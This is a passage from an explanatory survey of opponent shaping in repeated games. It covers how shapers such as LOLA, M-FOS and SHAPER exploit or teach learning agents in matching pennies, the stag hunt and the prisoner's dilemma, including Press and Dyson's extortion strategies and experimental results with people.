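This second round returns both totals to zero, and the cycle starts again. Over $T$ rounds the shaper gains $\tanh(\eta)\,T/2$, or about $\eta T/2$ when $\eta$ is small. With a step size of 0.1, the learner shows heads 55 percent of the time in even rounds and loses about 0.05 points per round on average.

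No other strategy does much better than alternating play. Assos and colleagues compared this learner with an idealised one that updates continuously. Against the continuous learner, the shaper's total depends only on the average of what it plays, so it gains nothing from timing, and in matching pennies the most it can get is zero. They proved that when payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, a learner that updates in separate rounds loses at most $\eta T/2$ more than the continuous one, and alternating play gains the shaper nearly that much.

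The shaper's gain grows with the learner's step size. In the extreme case, fictitious play, the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff against the shaper's past moves. This learner lacks a no-regret guarantee, and in matching pennies it can lose every round. Suppose it shows heads when the two totals are equal. The shaper shows heads and wins, the learner switches to tails, and the shaper wins again with tails, which makes the totals equal again. Predicting this learner is easy in matching pennies, although Assos and colleagues proved that planning well against it can be computationally hard in games where the sum of the players' payoffs varies.

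### Passive and active surplus

Alternating play is one of two ways to profit from a learner's delay. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied both in *No Coin Left Behind*, for a wide family of learners that includes Multiplicative Weights. They define the shaper's surplus as its earnings above the game's value. In a zero-sum game, all of this surplus is transferred from the learner.

The shaper collects passive surplus by repeating a strategy that guarantees it the value of the game. At first the learner gives some weight to actions that do badly against this strategy, and the shaper gains from them until the learner abandons them. An action that earns the learner $\delta$ less per round than its best one loses most of its weight after roughly $1/(\eta\delta)$ rounds. Larger mistakes end sooner, so the shaper gains on the order of $1/\eta$ in total from each bad action. With $N$ bad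 actions, passive surplus is of order $N/\eta$.

Matching pennies has no bad actions, because heads and tails do equally well against an even mix. We can add one by giving the learner a third option, showing nothing, which always loses it a point. A Multiplicative Weights learner starts with a third of its weight on this option, and a shaper that mixes heads and tails evenly collects about $0.41/\eta$ before the learner gives up the option.

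The shaper gains active surplus by alternating between two strategies whose average guarantees the game's value. Each strategy makes a different action look best to the learner, which always responds one round late. This surplus is of order $\eta T$. The table gives the shaper's total over 10,000 rounds.

| Learner's step size | Alternating play in matching pennies | Even mix, with the losing third option |
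|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 498 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 41 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 406 |

A learner with a large step size overreacts to recent rounds, while one with a small step size is slow to drop bad actions. Over $T$ rounds, a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances the losses from these two problems, making each of order $\sqrt{T}$. A learner that plays 100 times as many rounds therefore loses about ten times as much in total, but only a tenth as much per round.

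Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also simulated rock-paper-scissors, where no action is bad against an even mix. Playing a fixed even mix gained exactly nothing, while alternating play took a growing amount from each of three learning algorithms. For games with random payoffs, they proved that alternating play works with high probability. The surplus they guarantee is tiny because it is divided by the sixth power of the number of cells, which is more than $10^{17}$ when each player has 30 actions. Their simulation of such a game is better evidence of the practical size, and alternating play clearly took more than fixed play in it.

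These learners receive the payoff that every action would have earned. The results were much less clear for learners that received only the payoff of the action they took. In rock-paper-scissors, the median surplus from alternating play stayed near zero across 500 runs of 5,000 rounds, with a wide spread. Passive surplus still appeared in games with bad actions.

### Learners that work from noisy records

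A real learner may have errors in its record of past payoffs, and it may reduce its step size as it gains experience. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask whether these features protect the learner. They use the example of a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper leans toward the side that has worked best to cover, relying partly on inaccurate reports. The kicker knows the goalkeeper's learning rule but can't see the errors.

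Suppose the step size falls in proportion to $t^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Against Multiplicative Weights and several related learners, a shaper that repeats one strategy then earns at most a fixed passive surplus, however long the game lasts, because the learner drops its bad actions quickly enough. Alternating play still earns on the order of $T^{1-\rho}$ if the learner keeps responding to small changes in its record.

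The paper also describes a way to profit from a learner that has settled on a mix of equally good actions. Suppose the learner can show heads with either of two coins but tails with only one. All three options do equally well against an even mix of heads and tails, so Multiplicative Weights weights them equally and shows heads two-thirds of the time. The shaper shows heads slightly more than half the time, and moves closer to half as the game goes on, so that the learner stays near its original mix. This earns the shaper at least on the order of $T^{\rho}$. If it always showed heads, it would earn a third of a point per round at first, but the learner would soon move away.

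When $\rho$ is one half, both active methods earn on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, just as they would without noise. Noise does help the learner in one case, when the errors accumulate from round to round and $\rho$ is below one half. The errors then come to dominate the learner's choices, and it plays almost a pure strategy that a single round rarely changes. In matching pennies, a shaper that can't see the errors can then earn at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Without noise, alternating play would earn on the order of $T^{3/4}$ when $\rho$ is one quarter.

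### Learners without the guarantee

Learners in shaping experiments can lose far more. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER on repeated matching pennies against a naive learner that used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. SHAPER averaged 0.9 points per round out of a possible 1, and the learner averaged $-0.9$. M-FOS averaged 0.8 and its learner $-0.8$. Two naive learners averaged zero, which is also the Nash equilibrium payoff, so by either baseline SHAPER took 0.9 per round from the learner. Against SHAPER's actual moves, the better of always playing heads and always playing tails would have averaged at least zero, so the learner's regret grew by at least 0.9 per round.

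The same experiment included the Good Shepherd, a shaper that can react only to the previous round. It scored zero because the learner can adapt to its fixed rule or choose evenly at random between the two sides. SHAPER's memory lets it detect which side the learner currently favours, match it, and adjust after the learner's next update.

Khan and colleagues tested this explanation by clearing SHAPER's memory between episodes. SHAPER's score fell from 0.5 to zero when episodes lasted two rounds. It stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100 rounds, because SHAPER had time to work out the learner's current strategy within each episode.

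They also built a harder version, in which the players move around a grid and collect tokens that determine how likely they are to play each side. SHAPER averaged 0.14 per episode and the learner $-0.14$. When two naive learners trained together, the one in SHAPER's seat averaged $-0.10$. SHAPER's gain is thus 0.14 relative to zero, the value of matching pennies, but 0.24 relative to the naive learner in the same seat. By either measure, the learner loses as much as SHAPER gains.

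### Disguised and approximate zero-sum games

Changing the units distorted the accounting in the small game, and it can also hide a constant total. If all the learner's payoffs in matching pennies are divided by ten, SHAPER's gain of 0.9 appears next to a loss of 0.09 for the learner, and shaping seems to create 0.81 points per round. One can detect this by checking whether the learner's payoff in every cell equals a fixed number minus the same positive multiple of the shaper's. If it does, no outcome is better for both players than another, and rescaling the payoffs makes the total constant again.

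Some games give a leader no advantage even though the players' total payoff varies. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved this for weakly unilaterally competitive games, where a player who raises its own payoff by changing strategy never raises the other's, and a change that leaves its own payoff the same also leaves the other's the same. The following game is an example.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
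|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Up | 1, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Shaper plays Down | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The players' payoffs add up to 1 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere. The follower's best response is always Left, which is also the worst for the leader. The leader therefore gets at most its security level of 1, which is also its Nash equilibrium payoff. This result applies to followers that respond perfectly. Deng and colleagues' limit for learners relies on the constant sum, so it doesn't automatically extend to these games.

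Looser kinds of similarity to zero-sum games don't preserve the result. A game is strategically zero-sum if some zero-sum game gives each player the same ranking of its own strategies against anything the other might do. Leonardos and Melolidakis give this example:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

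Bottom is better for the leader whatever the follower plays, so the only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where both get zero. If the leader commits to an even mix, the follower is willing to play Left, and the leader gets 2.5 and the follower 0.5. Both players gain, so all of the leader's gain is new surplus. The traveler's dilemma, where commitment helps both players so much, belongs to another such class, the almost strictly competitive games.

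Even in a true zero-sum game, the matrix may leave out costs such as computing. Suppose SHAPER spent the equivalent of 0.2 points per round on computing to gain its advantage of 0.9. It would net 0.7 while the learner still lost 0.9, so shaping would reduce their combined payoff by 0.2. The shaper would profit if it spent anything less than 0.9, but if it spent nearly that much, almost everything the learner lost would be wasted. A learner that spent something to defend itself would reduce the combined payoff further.

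## Stag hunt, where a shaper can teach the better equilibrium

The opposite of a zero-sum game is a game of pure common interest, where both players get the same payoff in every cell. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) begins with this example.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

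Suppose the players are stuck at Bottom and Right, and the learner always plays the best response to the shaper's last move. If the shaper switches to Top, both get 0 for one round, one point less than before. The learner then switches to Left, and both get 2 in every later round. Whatever the shaper gains in such a game, the learner gains too, so all of the gain is new surplus. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes an algorithm by Stone and colleagues that leads a greedy partner of this kind to the best joint action.

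In a stag hunt, the players still agree on the best outcome, but trying for it is risky. In the payoffs below, which differ from those in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other player does.

| | Learner hunts stag | Learner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Shaper hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4 instead of 3. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric two-action game means hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag averages 2 and hare gives 3. A player should hunt stag only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will.

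Risk dominance affects which equilibrium learners reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe two players who best-respond to their beliefs and update them after each round. If both start out more than 75 percent confident that the other will hunt stag, they hunt stag, see each other do it and grow more confident. If both start below 75 percent, they settle on hare. If they start on different sides of the threshold, the outcome depends on which one changes its mind first.

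A shaper can commit to stag and leave the learner to adapt. The learner's best response is then stag, and both get 4. Each gains 1 over the baseline, the hare equilibrium. The shaper doesn't need to reward or punish the learner, since joint stag is already an equilibrium of a single round.

### What it costs to teach stag

The shaper has to wait for the learner to respond. Suppose the learner uses fictitious play, responding to how often the shaper has hunted stag, and starts with ten remembered hare choices. After $n$ stag choices, the frequency is $n/(n+10)$, which reaches 75 percent at $n = 30$ and passes it at $n = 31$. If the learner stays with hare when stag and hare are tied, it hunts stag from round 32.

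In each of the first 31 rounds, the shaper gets 0 instead of 3, so it gives up 93 points. After that it gains 1 point per round, so it needs 93 more rounds to make up the loss. The learner gets its usual 3 during the teaching and 4 afterwards, so it never loses anything.

| Total rounds | Shaper's gain | Learner's gain | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| 100 | −24 | 69 | +45 |
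| 124 | 0 | 93 | +93 |
| 1,000 | 876 | 969 | +1,845 |

The learner always gains more than the shaper, because the shaper bears all the losses from teaching. As a result, a self-interested shaper teaches too rarely. If the game lasts between 78 and 123 rounds, teaching would raise the total payoff but lower the shaper's own.

Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the shaper values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the round before. Teaching then pays only if the discounted gain exceeds the discounted cost:

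$$\frac{\delta^{31}}{1-\delta} > \frac{3\,(1-\delta^{31})}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^{31} > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

This requires $\delta$ to be above about 0.991. A shaper that discounts by 1 percent per round should therefore keep hunting hare, even if the game could go on forever. A perfectly patient shaper should do the same if the game has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round.

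LOLA, which accounts for only one learning step ahead, doesn't teach stag from the hare equilibrium. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that the shaper and the learner hunt stag, the shaper's payoff is $3 + x(4y - 3)$. When $x$ is zero, the shaper gets 3 whatever the learner does, so the "shape" term is zero. The "anticipate" term is negative because the learner is moving toward hare, and the full gradient is $-3 - 12\eta$. Only a shaper that maximizes its long-run payoff, as M-FOS does, has a reason to accept the early losses.

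### When rational players must reach the best outcome

Aumann and Sorin asked when repeated play guarantees cooperation. They considered two-player games with common interests, such as the stag hunt, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. Repetition alone isn't enough, because hunting hare in every round is still an equilibrium.

Aumann and Sorin therefore assumed that each player sees a small chance that the other is an automaton with a fixed strategy rather than a rational player. The automaton can react only to its partner's last few moves, and the possible automata must include every one that always repeats a single action. They proved that if that chance is small enough and the game long enough, equilibria in pure strategies exist, and all of them give payoffs close to the best pair.

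The proof relies on teaching. Suppose both players hunted hare in equilibrium. The shaper could pretend to be an automaton that always hunts stag. The learner would notice the unexpected move, conclude that it faced an automaton and experiment to find out which one. The payoff lost to these experiments is limited however long the game lasts, because the automaton soon forgets them. The learner would find that stag is its best response, and both players would get 4 for the rest of the game. The shaper would gain by deviating, so hunting hare cannot be an equilibrium.

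Every condition is needed. If automata can remember forever, the learner may be afraid to experiment. Aumann and Sorin constructed a game in which the players could get 3 each but are stuck at 2. The learner suspects its partner may be an automaton that offers the better outcome and then permanently punishes anyone who accepts. If this seems likely enough, the learner never accepts, so the shaper has no reason to make the offer.

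The theorem also fails for mixed strategies, even in very simple games. If both players get 1 for a single pair of actions and 0 otherwise, the game has mixed equilibria with average payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1. With three or more players, two can use each other's moves as a record that the third should be punished. So even players with no conflict of interest can fail to cooperate under fairly ordinary conditions. The frequency-tracking learner is easier to lead because it doesn't consider how its partner might retaliate.

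### Making one player care about both payoffs

Peysakhovich and Lerer found a way to get a player to teach stag without planning ahead. They changed its reward to a weighted average, with weight $1-\alpha$ on its own payoff and $\alpha$ on its partner's. In the stag hunt above, the confidence it needs to hunt stag then becomes

$$p^* = \tfrac{3}{4}(1-\alpha).$$

A player that weighs both payoffs equally needs to be only 37.5 percent confident that its partner will hunt stag. It therefore hunts stag in many situations where a selfish player would not, and this raises its partner's confidence. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any stag hunt, the range of starting beliefs that leads both players to hunt stag grows as either player becomes more prosocial. Making one player more prosocial can therefore raise that player's own long-run payoff, measured by the original rewards.

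In one experiment, pairs of gradient learners played a stag hunt in which each learner got 2 if both hunted stag and 1 for foraging, with varying penalties for hunting alone. Making one learner prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although some pairs still failed to coordinate.

With five players, the effect of making one prosocial depended on who played with whom. In a star network, where everyone plays only with the central player, making that player prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When everyone played with everyone else, a single prosocial player had little influence. In a project whose success depended on the lowest effort any player made, coordination was poor even when all five were prosocial.

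One player's influence also depended on whether its partner could discover the better outcome by accident. In the game Harvest, two agents move around a grid and pick plants. A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped because its partner often came across mature plants and learned to wait for them. Making one agent prosocial helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent and injures any agent that meets it alone. The chased agent usually ran into the stag before its partner arrived, and even a prosocial agent learned to stay away.

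Peysakhovich and Lerer add that if the partner can't adapt enough to learn to hunt stag, the player does better by being selfish. In a prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial player may also be exploited.

### Teaching between people

People sometimes teach this way without being told to. Economists call giving up payoff now to influence what another player does later "strategic teaching". *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) extends a standard model of learning from experience to include players who forecast how others learn. The extended model described and predicted people's behaviour better than the original.

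*Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) tested whether people teach more when teaching is more profitable. Pairs of people in Paris played one of four games for 20 rounds. Each game had a better and a worse equilibrium, and the better equilibrium's action was the best response only for a player at least 80 percent sure that the other would choose it too. The games differed in how much one player, the row player, lost per round while teaching and gained per round if it worked. Participants stated before each round what they expected their partner to do, so the researchers could count how often someone chose the better equilibrium's action even though it was not the best response to that expectation.

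| Row player's gain per round if teaching works | Row player's cost per round of teaching | Share of row players' choices that went against their beliefs in this way | Pairs that settled on the better equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 38% | 9 of 17 |
| 28 | 12 | 26% | 6 of 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 23% | 8 of 19 |
| 8 | 12 | 17% | 4 of 15 |

Row players taught most when they gave up little by teaching and stood to gain a lot, and least when they gave up a lot for little gain. Their partners had the same incentives in all four games, and the partners' rate of teaching stayed between 18 and 24 percent. This is fairly convincing evidence that incentives caused the differences in how much row players taught. The evidence that more teaching led to better outcomes is weaker, because each game had fewer than 20 pairs.

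While a row player was teaching, the learner earned 37 points per round instead of the 32 from the worse equilibrium, so it gained even before the teaching worked.

Teaching also depends on how quickly the learner responds. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) studied this with two games that each had a single pure-strategy equilibrium. Fixed pairs again played for 20 rounds and stated their beliefs. In one game 17 of 32 pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there, and in the other 16 of 32 did. Many of the remaining pairs included someone who had tried to teach. In these pairs, the researchers counted 22 cases in which a player chose the equilibrium action at least three times in a row before giving up. These attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In one pair, the teacher persisted for ten rounds, and the other player would have earned 37 percent more by playing the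 equilibrium action from round 4.

The researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to old observations. In their model, an observation's weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ each round, so a player with $\gamma$ near zero considers only the last round, and a player with $\gamma = 1$ weighs all rounds equally. In the first game, $\gamma$ averaged 0.56 among players who followed a successful teacher and 0.85 among players in pairs that failed.

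These values would make a large difference in the stag hunt above. After a long run of hare, $n$ stag choices raise the learner's belief in stag to $1 - \gamma^n$. With $\gamma$ at 0.56, the learner switches after 3 stag choices, and the shaper breaks even after 12 rounds in total. With $\gamma$ at 0.85, the learner needs 9 stag choices, and the shaper breaks even after 36 rounds, which is too late for a 20-round game.

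Teachers also need to meet the same learner again. When Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues gave players a new partner every round, the share of equilibrium choices in rounds 11 to 20 of the second game fell from 55 to 7 percent. In the first game, the share eventually rose to 93 percent because players could reach the equilibrium by ruling out bad actions one after another, with little need for teaching. Glenn Ellison showed in 1997 that one patient player can still move a whole population of short-sighted learners to an equilibrium if those learners learn quickly enough.

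### When the players prefer different equilibria

In a stag hunt, the shaper and the learner want the same equilibrium, unlike in the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players have settled on the learner's favourite, Bottom and Right, and the learner tracks how often the shaper plays each move and remembers ten plays of Bottom. The shaper can move it to Left by playing Top 21 times. Both get nothing during these rounds, so compared with staying at Bottom and Right, the shaper loses 21 points and the learner loses 42. After that, the shaper gains 1 point per round and the learner loses 1. The shaper breaks even after 42 rounds in total, when the learner is 63 points behind. All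 of the shaper's gain after the switch comes from the learner, and the teaching rounds also reduce their combined payoff.

The result looks better when compared with the game's mixed equilibrium, where the players often fail to coordinate and average 2/3 each. Moving from there to the shaper's preferred equilibrium gains the shaper 4/3 and the learner 1/3. Teaching any equilibrium can help two players who can't coordinate, but the shaper gets most of the benefit.

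If both players try to teach, they may not settle on any outcome. Aumann and Sorin showed that their theorem does not hold in this game. Each player could force its favourite equilibrium by pretending to be an automaton, but they can't both succeed, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists once the possible automata are varied enough.

Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, observed a similar conflict between people. Their game had three equilibria, one that the row player liked best, one that the column player liked best, and a compromise that gave both an intermediate payoff. Only 3 of 17 pairs had settled on an equilibrium after 20 rounds, and 9 had after 30. Of these nine, five settled on the row player's favourite and four on the column player's. More persistent teachers tended to get their way at the other player's expense. No pair settled on the compromise,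 although it had the largest total payoff. This may be partly because each player had an alternative to the compromise action that paid at least as much whatever the other player did.

### Learners led to stag and then abandoned

A learner that has switched to stag can get nothing if the shaper goes back to hare. Suppose the shaper hunts stag 1,000 times, including the 31 teaching rounds, and then hunts hare. The frequency-tracking learner has by then gained 969 points compared with hunting hare throughout. It then hunts stag alone for 324 rounds, losing 972 points, before it has seen enough hare choices to switch back. Whenever the shaper leaves, the learner ends up 2 to 4 points worse off than if it had always hunted hare, because the longer they hunt stag together, the longer the learner continues alone.

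The shaper doesn't profit from switching to hare, since it would get 3 per round instead of the 4 it gets from stag. This is also true in the last round and in versions of the game where a hare is worth more if the other player hunts stag, as long as joint stag is worth even more. The danger comes from shapers that make mistakes, leave the game or find something better to do.

When the outcome being taught isn't an equilibrium, at least one player can gain by deviating from it. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues also examined data from an experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz. The game had only one pure-strategy equilibrium, and another outcome was better for both players, but the column player could gain by deviating from that outcome. Six of 27 pairs settled on the better outcome, and in all six the column player deviated in the last round.

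A learner with a short memory loses less if the shaper switches to hare. After a long run of joint stag, a learner with $\gamma$ at 0.56 returns to hare after the shaper plays hare once, and loses 3 points. With $\gamma$ at 0.85, it takes two rounds to return and loses 6. But the learner with the shorter memory will also return to hare if the shaper plays hare by accident, and the shaper then has to give up points again to teach it to play stag.

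## Prisoner's dilemma, where the total can grow while the learner is exploited

In a stag hunt, neither player wants to leave the best joint outcome after reaching it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both do. These are the most common payoffs, with the shaper's first in each cell:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shaper defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

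Defecting always earns a player more points, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. It also has the smallest total payoff, at 2 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 5 when only one player cooperates. A shaper that gets a defecting learner to cooperate therefore raises the total even if the shaper keeps defecting.

### Single moves and rules

A learner that judges each move only by what it earns in that round learns to defect, however often the shaper cooperates. If the shaper cooperates with probability $x$, defecting earns the learner $1 + x$ more than cooperating, so the incentive to defect grows as the shaper cooperates more.

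*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) studies learners of this kind. From time to time, each learner compares its current move with the alternative and is more likely to switch if the alternative would earn more. A sensitivity parameter sets how strongly the difference in earnings affects the chance of switching. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2, then by the paper's formula two equally sensitive learners both defect in 25 percent of rounds at a sensitivity of zero, 78 percent at 2 and 99 percent at 5. In the paper's example with unequal learners, the more sensitive one defected more often and earned more.

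A shaper can do more if the learner chooses a rule for a whole episode, because the learner's payoff then depends on how the shaper reacts to its moves. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a simple condition for when a gradient learner moves toward cooperation. Let $c$ be what a player gives up by cooperating and $b$ what its partner gains, and let $r$ be how much more likely the shaper is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. If the learner cooperates in one more round, it loses $c$ and gains $br$ on average. It therefore moves toward cooperation when $r$ is above $c/b$ and toward defection when $r$ is below $c/b$.

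With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold is one half. A shaper can exploit the learner by staying just above it. Suppose the shaper cooperates 60 percent of the time after the learner cooperates, and never after it defects. A learner that always cooperates then earns 0.2 per round and the shaper earns 1.4, whereas each would earn 1 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating is still the learner's best choice, because it would earn 0 by defecting.

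### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a general version of this strategy, which they call extortion. The shaper reacts only to the previous round. It cooperates with probability $p_1$ after both players cooperated, $p_2$ after only the shaper did, $p_3$ after only the learner did, and $p_4$ after both defected.

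Press and Dyson derived their result with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. Let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the long-run shares of these four outcomes. The shaper's overall rate of cooperation is $v_1 + v_2$. It is also $p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + p_3v_3 + p_4v_4$, since each round follows one of the four outcomes. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(p_1 - 1)v_1 + (p_2 - 1)v_2 + p_3v_3 + p_4v_4 = 0.$$

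This equation holds whatever the learner does, and the shaper controls all four coefficients. For each outcome, let $a$ be the shaper's payoff and $b$ now be the learner's. The shaper sets the coefficient to

$$\phi\,\big[(a - 1) - \chi(b - 1)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a positive number small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. The equation then becomes a relation between the two average payoffs, $s_1$ for the shaper and $s_2$ for the learner:

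$$s_1 - 1 = \chi\,(s_2 - 1).$$

The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the shaper's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times the learner's. Press and Dyson also proved that the learner can't change this relation by remembering more rounds or switching strategies quickly.

For a factor of 3, the four coefficients are $-4\phi$, $-13\phi$, $7\phi$ and 0. Setting $\phi$ to 1/26, the midpoint of its allowed range, gives cooperation probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

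Suppose a learner that has always defected cooperates once and then goes back to defecting. In the round where it cooperates, it gets 1 point less than if it had defected. The shaper then cooperates with probability 7/26, and after each round in which only the shaper cooperates, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. The learner therefore gets 5 points instead of 1 for an average of 7/13 rounds, a gain of 28/13 points. After subtracting the 1 point it gave up, the learner is 15/13 points ahead, so it has a reason to cooperate more.

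The learner does best if it always cooperates. The shaper then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the average payoffs are

$$s_1 = \frac{7 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 5}{11} = \frac{41}{11} \approx 3.73, \qquad s_2 = \frac{7 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 0}{11} = \frac{21}{11} \approx 1.91.$$

Press and Dyson simulated learners that took small steps to raise their own payoff against a shaper with a factor of 5. Every learner reached full cooperation, which gave the shaper 3.94 and the learner 1.59, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens. As the factor rises without limit, the shaper's best payoff approaches 4.33 and the learner's falls toward 1, where the learner has no reason to cooperate.

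### Who gains from extortion

The accounting for a factor of 3 depends on whether the two players would otherwise have defected or cooperated.

| Baseline | Shaper's gain | Learner's change | Transferred | Created | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (1, 1) | 2.73 | +0.91 | 0 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation (3, 3) | 0.73 | −1.09 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.36 |

Extortion is a Pareto improvement over mutual defection and raises the total payoff from 2 to 5.64. Compared with mutual cooperation, however, the shaper's gain comes entirely from the learner, who loses 1.5 times as much as the shaper gains.

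For two selfish learners, mutual defection is usually the more realistic baseline. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners that started with random strategies, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Each learner tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6 percent of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection.

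But selfish learners don't always end up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners playing against one another. When all of them learned at the same rate, they settled on defection. When their rates varied widely, slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the population to settle on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, with payoffs close to those of full cooperation. An extortioner would take payoff from such a population and reduce the total.

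### LOLA and M-FOS

Press and Dyson designed their strategies by hand, whereas LOLA and M-FOS find theirs through training. In the original experiments with both methods, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. These values are what a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 produce, with 2 subtracted from each payoff.

The table uses two naive learners as the baseline. Each scored −1.99 in the LOLA experiment and −1.98 in the M-FOS experiment, which used two different optimisers to train M-FOS.

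| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Transferred | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | 0 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.16 | 1.31 |
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 | 0 | 1.24 |

The learner gained 0.45 against LOLA, so both players did better than two naive learners but worse than they would have under mutual cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also found that two LOLA players got −1.04 each, close to the payoff from mutual cooperation, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. A naive learner facing a LOLA player would therefore gain half a point by switching to LOLA, and its partner would gain 0.24. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, did slightly worse against LOLA than LOLA did.

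M-FOS trained with PPO pushed the learner's payoff below −2, which is what each player gets for mutual defection. The players' total payoff still rose from −3.96 to −2.65 because they defected together less often. A fixed strategy can't push a best-responding learner below −2, since the learner can guarantee itself that payoff by always defecting.

A fixed extortioner can't push a learner below the mutual-defection payoff, even if the learner plays badly. The extortion relation keeps both players on the same side of that payoff. They can't both be below it here, because mutual defection has the smallest total of the four outcomes.

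M-FOS avoids these limits by changing its strategy between the learner's updates. Lu and colleagues observed that it first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. Because the learner updates in small steps, it was still cooperating when M-FOS started to defect. By the time the learner had moved toward defection, M-FOS was rewarding cooperation again.

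The researchers then gave the learner a defence against this by letting it see M-FOS's next strategy and take a thousand gradient steps toward a best response before playing. M-FOS's payoff fell from −0.51 to −0.71, and its strategy came to resemble Press and Dyson's extortion. Given the payoff matrix, the learner can't have averaged more than −1.58. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount this discovery in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. They point out that M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the extortion strategy, which theorists had found only a decade earlier.

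The results depended heavily on the optimiser. With the genetic algorithm, the naive learner ended up better off than in the baseline. Against a LOLA player, the genetic algorithm produced scores of −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA, while PPO produced −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost mutual cooperation. For their main results, Lu and colleagues used whichever optimiser did better for M-FOS. These results show what a shaper can achieve, but a typical training run may leave the learner much better off.

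The transfer was much larger in the Coin Game, a version of the dilemma on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was theirs. Two ordinary PPO learners scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS replaced one of them, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the remaining learner scored −24.62. Of M-FOS's gain of 40.01, 28.87 came from the learner's loss and 11.14 from an increase in the combined score. Two M-FOS players scored 20.56 each, for a combined score more than twice that of the mixed pair.

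### Extorting a frozen network

In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, the frozen network and the new agent that learned to extort it also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

With A2C, a standard training method, the new agent reached about 1.25 per round, which leaves the frozen learner at most 0.5. Compared with mutual cooperation, the agent gained 0.25 and the learner lost at least 0.5. With the paper's own method, which has the agent predict how the game will continue, the new agent reached only about 0.9. It got more than the learner, but both got less than they would have from mutual cooperation.

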